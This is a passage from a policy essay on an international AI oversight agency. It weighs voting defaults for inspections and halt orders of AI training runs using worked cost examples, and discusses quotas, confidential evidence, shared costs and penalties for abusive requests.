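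In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) recommend agreements between two governments that give them oversight of AI laboratories, while other states prepare an international inspectorate. In 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms they studied from two-party arms control agreements, the parties inspected each other. An American–Chinese agreement might well follow that pattern and need no council. The voting rule would matter only once other countries joined and wanted the power to start inspections themselves.

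### Sending inspectors and ordering a halt

Some AI companies want an international body that could do more than inspect. OpenAI argues that one of the body's goals should be to let the world slow the most advanced AI development when necessary. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind support the idea but haven't helped work out the details. One of those details is who could order a halt.

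Some invented costs show why a halt order needs a different default from an inspection. Suppose a missed violation costs the world 100, a needless inspection costs 1 and a needless halt costs 20. If *p* is the chance that there is a violation, acting is worthwhile when

*p* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × the cost of acting needlessly

An inspection is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. A halt is worthwhile only when *p* is above 20/120, or about 17%.

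The default matters most when the council can't agree. Suppose it reaches no decision on 100 requests, 10 of which concern real violations. A red-light filter would let all 100 inspections go ahead, and a green-light filter would stop them all.

| Decision | Cost if all 100 go ahead | Cost if none go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 90 needless inspections × 1 = 90 | 10 missed violations × 100 = 1,000 |
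| Halt order | 90 needless halts × 20 = 1,800 | 10 missed violations × 100 = 1,000 |

With the same suspicions and the same undecided council, the red-light filter is much better for inspections and clearly worse for halts.

The 1% figure holds only if inspectors always find a violation in time to stop it. If they succeeded 40% of the time, an inspection would be worthwhile when the suspicion exceeded 2.4%, and if they succeeded 10% of the time, when it exceeded 9%. At a declared data centre where the operator could delete everything before they arrived, their chance of success might be only 1%, and the suspicion would have to exceed 50%. The default of going ahead therefore suits a search for hidden chips much better than a search for software that can be deleted.

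An agency can also use inspections to decide which projects to halt. Suppose it inspects 1,000 sites and 100 of them are breaking the rules. The inspectors find evidence at 60 of those 100, and mistakenly think they have found it at 45 of the other 900. The chance that a site is breaking the rules is then 57% if inspectors report evidence (60 out of 105), well above the 17% needed for a halt, and 4.5% if they don't (40 out of 895), well below it. If a single vote settled both whether to inspect and whether to halt, the agency would have to decide on the halt without this information.

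The council of twenty also shows a political danger. If halts followed the same red-light rule, A could halt a project in B with four abstentions, and B could do the same to A. Each power would be exposing its AI industry to shutdown by its rival, which is close to the collusion that major states would fear under a hardware system. A state can resist inspectors at the gate, but it couldn't do the same if chips enforced the halt automatically.

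However, requiring 15 votes to approve a halt could be too strict. If A asked for a halt in B, A's five allies and all nine unaligned states would have only 14 votes, so the request would fail unless one of B's own allies voted for it. With a threshold of 12, A's allies could halt the project if seven unaligned states joined them, but not on their own.

### When a default could suit halt orders

A short pause in training is the best candidate for a red-light filter. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume a paused run with little lost work. If the cost of 20 is for a 30-day halt and is proportional to its length, a three-day pause costs 2 and is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 2%. But the pause would have little benefit unless the council reached a decision within those three days.

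The agency would need much stronger evidence to stop a service that people already use, unless the AI model behind it was causing an emergency. A hospital or power company that depends on the model could suffer harm within minutes, and a short halt might be almost as damaging as a long one.

Beliefs about the danger also change the answer. If the harm from a missed violation is set at 2,000 instead of 100, and the harm from a halt at 20, a halt is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 1%, the same threshold as for an inspection in the original example. Scher and colleagues regard artificial superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival, so they could reasonably choose a figure far above 2,000. A government that thinks the danger is small would use a lower figure and reject a default that makes sense to Scher and colleagues. No voting rule can settle that disagreement,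 though negotiators could narrow it by agreeing on particular warning signs.

A halt could start by default when one of these signs appeared, such as a disabled monitoring device or a refusal to admit inspectors. The sign should raise the chance of a violation above the 17% needed in the example, and the accused state's rivals should be unable to produce the sign themselves. A refusal to admit inspectors to a military base wouldn't always qualify, because an honest government might refuse too.

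Under the Scher draft, some halts already go ahead by default. If monitoring of a declared training run reveals worrying behaviour, the agency's staff can order a pause until they consider it safe to continue. No council member has to approve the pause, though the United States or China could veto it. Staff can therefore act quickly, but either country could use its veto to protect its own companies.

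The same draft lets the agency's director-general lower the limit on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk. This would halt every run above the new limit. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. A similar rule would suit individual halts, because the agency could stop a dangerous run immediately, but a deadlocked council could not keep a company closed indefinitely. An accused state would then benefit from delay, but only after the 30 days.

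The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires approval to start an inspection but lets it continue unless a majority votes to stop it. That order makes sense when starting is the most intrusive step and the evidence doesn't disappear quickly. An AI agency should use the opposite order, with the more demanding vote on whether to continue, because a suspect training run could finish before the council met and a long halt does more damage than a short one.

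An agency would need fewer halt orders if it required permission before training began. Under the Scher draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing. While an inspector is undecided, the chips stay idle without a halt order. But either country could hold up the other's harmless projects for commercial reasons.

### Changes that might get the right used

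An AI agency that copied only the Chemical Weapons Convention's vote could also end up with an inspection right that no government uses. The vote probably isn't the reason governments don't request inspections, so the agency could keep it and change other parts of the procedure. The five changes below are untested in an AI agency, and each creates a new problem.

#### Requests by the agency's own staff

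If staff could request inspections, no government would have to make the accusation and risk a retaliatory request. This would also help when a violation worries every government slightly but none enough to request an inspection itself. The OPCW's staff have no such power, and staff under the Scher draft would still need American and Chinese approval.

There is some precedent for giving this work to an international body. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out nine of the 13 mechanisms for checking suspected violations in their data, but only 21% of mechanisms of all kinds. The sample is tiny, and carrying out an inspection is separate from deciding to start one.

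The new risk is that staff would avoid offending the states that pay for the agency, as the European Commission did when it proposed no fine for Spain. A published list of warning signs that obliged staff to act would reduce their discretion, but it would also show violators which signs to avoid.

A request from the agency's staff would not have a requesting state's loyal allies in the council to support it. If the staff asked to inspect an unaligned member of the council of twenty, both blocs could oppose the request to avoid setting a precedent. Together they would have 11 votes and would need only four of the other eight unaligned states to stop the inspection.

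#### Yearly quotas

Quotas address the belief that requesting an inspection is a hostile act. They would have to set a minimum number of inspections as well as a maximum, because a maximum of 20 a year would still allow none. If every state with large data centres received at least two inspections a year, an inspection would no longer imply that the state had done something wrong.

The agency could choose most sites by lottery and add a few because of a suspicion. If one inspection in four were based on suspicion, an outsider couldn't tell which one, so this would also help to hide intelligence. The method works less well for a secret site, because a lottery among declared data centres would never choose an anonymous warehouse. The agency would have to include some ordinary warehouses and factories in the lottery, and their owners might object.

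*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections of data centres as feasible now but labour-intensive. Suppose each one takes ten inspectors ten days, including travel and the report, and an inspector can spend 150 days a year on such work. Two inspections a year in each of ten states would take 14 inspectors, and twenty a year in each would take 134. A high quota could therefore use up the staff needed for urgent searches.

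A guilty state might also ask a friendly state to request inspections of harmless sites, which would use up the guilty state's quota. Limiting each requesting state to a few inspections and reserving some for the agency's staff would make this harder.

#### Confidential evidence

Governments may avoid requesting an inspection because the request would reveal what their spies can see. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. An AI agency could let a few security-cleared officials examine such evidence and tell the council only whether it met an agreed standard.

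The Scher draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it also requires the agency's staff to pass all the information they receive to the United States and China. A Chinese engineer reporting a secret Chinese project would have good reason to worry that the staff would reveal their identity to China. A third country with a source inside either government would have the same worry about its source.

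Secrecy also makes it easier to fabricate an accusation. The accused state can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, and council members who doubt the officials have no way to check their judgement. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* instead requires its Director-General to send an inspection request to every member within 24 hours. An AI agency might keep the evidence secret during the inspection, then give it to a small review panel if the accused state complained of abuse.

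#### Shared costs

One government bears the burden of requesting an inspection, while every member may benefit from the result. The agency could pay for the inspection and arrange neutral transport in advance. This would help small countries most, but the expense of flights and laboratory work is a minor part of what discourages large ones.

A reverse-majority vote would also make the agency's budget a target for members that want to stop inspections. In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General warned members not to expect the organisation to meet growing demands "without budgetary implications". In the Scher draft, the council's members provide the agency's regular budget, so at first the United States or China could cripple inspections by not paying. A reserve fund that members paid into in advance would weaken this power.

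States could also share the political burden of a request by making it together. However, if requesting states can't vote but still count towards the total, a large enough group could make its request impossible to stop. If five members of the council of twenty jointly asked to inspect a sixth, only 14 members could vote, and stopping a request takes 15 votes. The agreement could avoid this by excluding only one of the requesting states from the vote.

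#### Penalties for abuse

Penalties could reassure states that fear harassment, and so make the leading AI powers more willing to join. They could also discourage states from answering an honest request with a vindictive one. But they might make honest governments even more reluctant to request inspections.

Suppose a penalized government loses 10 units. If the council penalized 60% of abusive requests and, by mistake, 5% of honest ones, an abuser would lose 6 on average and an honest government 0.5. If it instead penalized every request whose inspection found nothing, an honest government with a two-in-three chance of that result would lose 6.7 on average. The penalty should therefore depend on evidence of bad faith, such as forged documents or an observer caught collecting unrelated secrets.

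A review after the inspection could catch abuse that the earlier vote had failed to stop. If a finding of abuse took two-thirds of the twenty-member council, or 14 votes, B's bloc and the nine unaligned states could punish A even if all of A's allies objected. However, A's bloc and eight of the unaligned states could punish B for an honest request. An independent panel would be a safer judge than the council, provided that neither power could block appointments to it, as the United States has done with the World Trade Organization's appeals judges.
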